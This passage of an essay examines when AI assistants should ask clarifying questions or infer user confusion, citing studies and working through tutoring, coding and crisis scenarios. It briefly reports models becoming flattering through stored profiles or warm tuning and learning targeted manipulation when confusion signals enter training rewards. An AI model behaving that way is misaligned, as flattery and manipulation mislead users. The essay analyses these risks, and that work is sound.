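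The researchers tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the users were simulated and the researchers chose the penalty for each question, so developers can't use the result to judge how much a real person minds being asked.

Without such a method, models tend to ask too little. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) gave six models real search questions, more than half of them ambiguous. For instance, "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" has one answer for the recording and another for the tour. The models rarely asked which meaning the user intended.

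The researchers then had each model produce ten answers and read them before replying. The model was supposed to ask for clarification if the answers reflected different readings of the question, and to say it didn't know if they contradicted one another on the facts. Accuracy rose for all six models, with Qwen3-14B going from 40% to about 60%. But the score left out questions that a model declined to answer, and declining accounted for most of the gain in the Qwen models. The models still had trouble telling an unclear question from a gap in their own knowledge.

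Telling a model to ask more questions can slow users down. In a study of 201 people, *CollabLLM* (2025) compared an ordinary model, the same model with instructions to be proactive, and a version trained to collaborate over a whole conversation. People finished 10.4% faster with the trained version than with the ordinary one, and 15.6% faster than with the proactive one. They therefore took about 6% longer with the proactive model than with the ordinary one. The proactive model had trouble remembering what people had told it and could be repetitive. Asking for the same information again burdens the user more than asking the first time, and it yields nothing new.

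### Good questions can make people less careful

*Is That Clear?* tested a less obvious drawback of asking questions. Its 180 participants made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person saw one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each failed one. For example, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suited their answer but would take two weeks to arrive, missing the one-week deadline.

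| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The questions made people feel better understood and ask less often for changes to suit their preferences. But they raised acceptance of flawed recommendations almost as much as of correct ones, so they didn't make people better at telling the two apart. People accepted flawed recommendations 60% of the time when the flaw concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43% of the time when it concerned something else.

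The decisions were hypothetical, and people might check more carefully before spending their own money. Still, the pattern is plausible, because someone who has just discussed installation with an assistant will tend to assume installation is settled. An assistant that asks a question should therefore check its answer most carefully on the subject it asked about, and it shouldn't treat the user's satisfaction as evidence that the answer is right.

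### Why "Do you understand?" is a bad question

People are much worse at knowing whether they have understood an explanation than at knowing whether they want to install a lock themselves, which they usually know. *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 1994) compared what students said in 44 tutoring sessions on research methods with their exam scores and final grades. Students' replies to "Do you understand?" were very misleading. The quality of their answers to questions about the subject was the most reliable guide to what they knew, while the quality of the questions they asked helped only a little. Students may not notice what they have missed, and they may say yes out of politeness, since "no" implies that the tutor explained it badly.

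Experiments on reading find the same weakness. Researchers have people read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and then take a test. They often measure the match with a statistic called gamma:

γ = (pairs of texts ranked in the right order − pairs ranked in the wrong order) / (all such pairs)

Readers' ability to judge which texts they understood better can be scored on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect judgement gives 1. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* (2026) reports that average scores cluster around 0.25 to 0.27. At 0.27, a reader correctly picks the better understood of two texts about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

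A short task can help people judge their own understanding more accurately. *Teachers’ monitoring of students’ text comprehension* describes experiments in which people wrote down keywords for each text some time after reading it, then rated their understanding. Gamma rose to about 0.70 in adults, which means their ratings put about 85% of pairs of texts in the right order, but only to about 0.40 in sixth-graders. The delay matters because people can repeat phrases from a text they have just read without having understood it.

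However, in *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?*, students still overestimated their understanding after explaining what they had studied, whether in writing, aloud or in a chat.

Chatbots may add to the problem. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, randomly assigned 85 people to a standard chatbot or one of three versions designed to make them think. After learning about a concept with the standard chatbot, people rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5, but a researcher graded it at 1.90 out of 3, the lowest score of the four groups. People whose chatbot prompted them to explain the concept themselves rated their understanding at 4.32 and scored 2.36. The groups were small, and the differences in scores on this task weren't statistically significant.

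These findings undermine the assumption that users will answer truthfully. If only half of the people who need help admit it when asked, the value of asking with the weaker detector falls from +0.15 to about −0.18, which is worse than saying nothing. At least 77% would have to admit it for asking to be worthwhile.

The assistant can avoid the problem by asking about the subject instead of how the user feels. "Which two fractions would you multiply?" takes no longer to answer than "Does that make sense?", and it also reveals the mistake of a user who confidently squares 4/52.

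### Five safeguards

Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't limit what else a developer does with the estimate. Five further rules would, and each has a price:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Use the estimate only within the conversation | A lasting record of someone's difficulties | The assistant has to discover the same difficulty again next week |
| Let it change the form of an explanation but not its claims | Agreement or omission to please a confused or annoyed user | Extra checking, because a simpler explanation can easily become a false one |
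| Keep it out of training rewards | A model that learns to make signs of confusion disappear | A plentiful source of information about which explanations fail |
| Let users switch it off | Unwanted monitoring and condescension | Some people who would benefit will go without |
| Judge success by what users can later do alone | Mistaking an easy conversation for learning | Time, follow-up tests and users willing to take them |

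Evidence for the first of these is indirect. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, stored profiles made several models more agreeable, so forgetting them should reduce flattery as well as protect privacy. But those profiles described the person in general, and a note containing only "got stuck on fractions" might do less harm.

It is hard to guarantee that changing an assistant's tone will leave its claims unchanged, as Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models showed. An instruction to change only the tone may not work, so a developer has to compare the claims in the finished answers.

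The third guards against the targeted manipulation in Williams and colleagues' simulations, but a developer can break it by accident. If the developer leaves the estimate out of training but releases whichever version produces the fewest signs of confusion, the estimate still affects how the released model behaves.

People in the dashboard study wanted to see and adjust what the chatbot had inferred, so a switch appeals to users in principle. But if few people use optional help, few will probably look for a setting either, and most will keep the default. A switch may also stop the assistant from acting on an estimate without stopping the model from forming one.

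Researchers have run trials that measure how well people later perform without help, and the results can reverse a first impression. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, and a week later it was still 3.9 points ahead.

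Students who had AI write for them handed in better essays in the first session but lost that advantage when they wrote another alone. This comparison is weak because they chose to work that way and made up only 9% of those who used AI, probably fewer than ten people. The main result is much stronger, and it differs from the result in Turkey, where practising with an ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores. Neither students' satisfaction nor the quality of their practice work would have shown which group was learning. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that the features students rate highly, such as immediate answers, may be the ones that teach them least.

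Later performance is informative only if the comparison is fair. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that, among students learning to write proofs, every 100 extra messages to a chatbot were associated with a score about 3 points lower on the next exam. The analysis adjusted for earlier scores and confidence, but students who found the new material hard might have both sent more messages and scored lower for that reason. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that evidence is especially limited on whether students retain what they learn from language-model tutors.

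### A student practising algebra

Suppose a student rewrites 3(x + 2) = 18 as 3x + 2 = 18. The assistant doesn't need to estimate confusion, because the student's work shows the mistake. It can ask the student to try x = 1 in both left-hand sides. The first gives 9 and the second gives 5, so the expressions aren't equivalent. If the student fails twice after a hint, the assistant should explain the mistake. It should leave the student alone if they are slow but correct.

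Eleftheriou and colleagues' results support giving hints. On a logic puzzle, people whose chatbot gave guided hints scored far higher than people who used the standard chatbot (d = 1.14), although the study was a single session with about 20 people in each group.

The rule against keeping estimates may be too strict here, because a tutor that forgets everything can't plan next week's practice. It could keep a list of the kinds of problem the student got wrong and discard its guesses about how the student felt. The student can check the list against their own work, which they can't do with a record of supposed boredom. Having the student solve a similar equation without help a week later would show whether the tutoring had worked.

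### A professional who wants code fixed

A programmer who asks an assistant to repair a script usually wants a working script, so the uncertainty that matters is about the request. Suppose the script deletes inactive accounts, and the assistant is 80% sure that "inactive" means no login for 90 days. If a wrong guess does 10 units of harm and a question does 0.5, asking has a net benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the assistant is equally unsure what to call a variable, and a bad name does only 0.5 units of harm, asking has a net benefit of 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the assistant should pick a name without asking.

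The programmer also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model to ask for information that affects the result and that users can realistically provide. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions, though a language model did the judging.

Timing also matters because users need time to recover from a badly timed interruption. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an assistant can keep working while it waits for a reply. It could send the question about inactive accounts immediately, then repair the rest of the script.

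Guesses about the programmer's mood add little here, so they can be off by default. The right measure of success is whether the code works and keeps working, unless the programmer says they want to learn. In that case, the assistant should behave more as it does with the algebra student. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI.

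### A distressed person at night

Suppose someone tells an assistant at two in the morning that they can't see the point any more. If they need help, the benefit of offering it may be enormous. If that benefit is 100 and the harm of showing a crisis line's number to someone who doesn't need it is 1, the assistant should act when the chance that the person needs help is above about 1%. The hypothetical crisis detector's alarms were right only 12% of the time, but that is well above 1%, so the assistant should give the number and ask directly whether the person is safe.

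The same 12% may not justify a stronger response. If we rate the harm of alerting a relative or the police at 20 for a person who isn't in danger, because of the lost privacy and a frightening visit, the threshold rises to about 17%. These figures are invented, and people will disagree about them, but they show why a company needs a separate threshold for each action rather than a single judgment that a user is "at risk".

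Asking can make the assistant more certain of its estimate, but "I'm fine" is no more reliable here than "I understand" is in a lesson. The assistant should keep the number in its reply even if the person says they don't need it. It can be gentle and brief, but it shouldn't agree that the situation is hopeless or soften a warning about a dangerous dose.

A user should be able to switch off guesses about their mood in ordinary conversations. The case for keeping a crisis check on is stronger, provided that the company tells users about it and doesn't use the results for anything else. A test of unaided performance makes no sense for this person, but a company could ask, with consent, whether they reached someone who could help and how they were a few days later. Conversation length would be a particularly bad measure, because the best conversation might be a short one that ends when the person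 goes to wake a friend.
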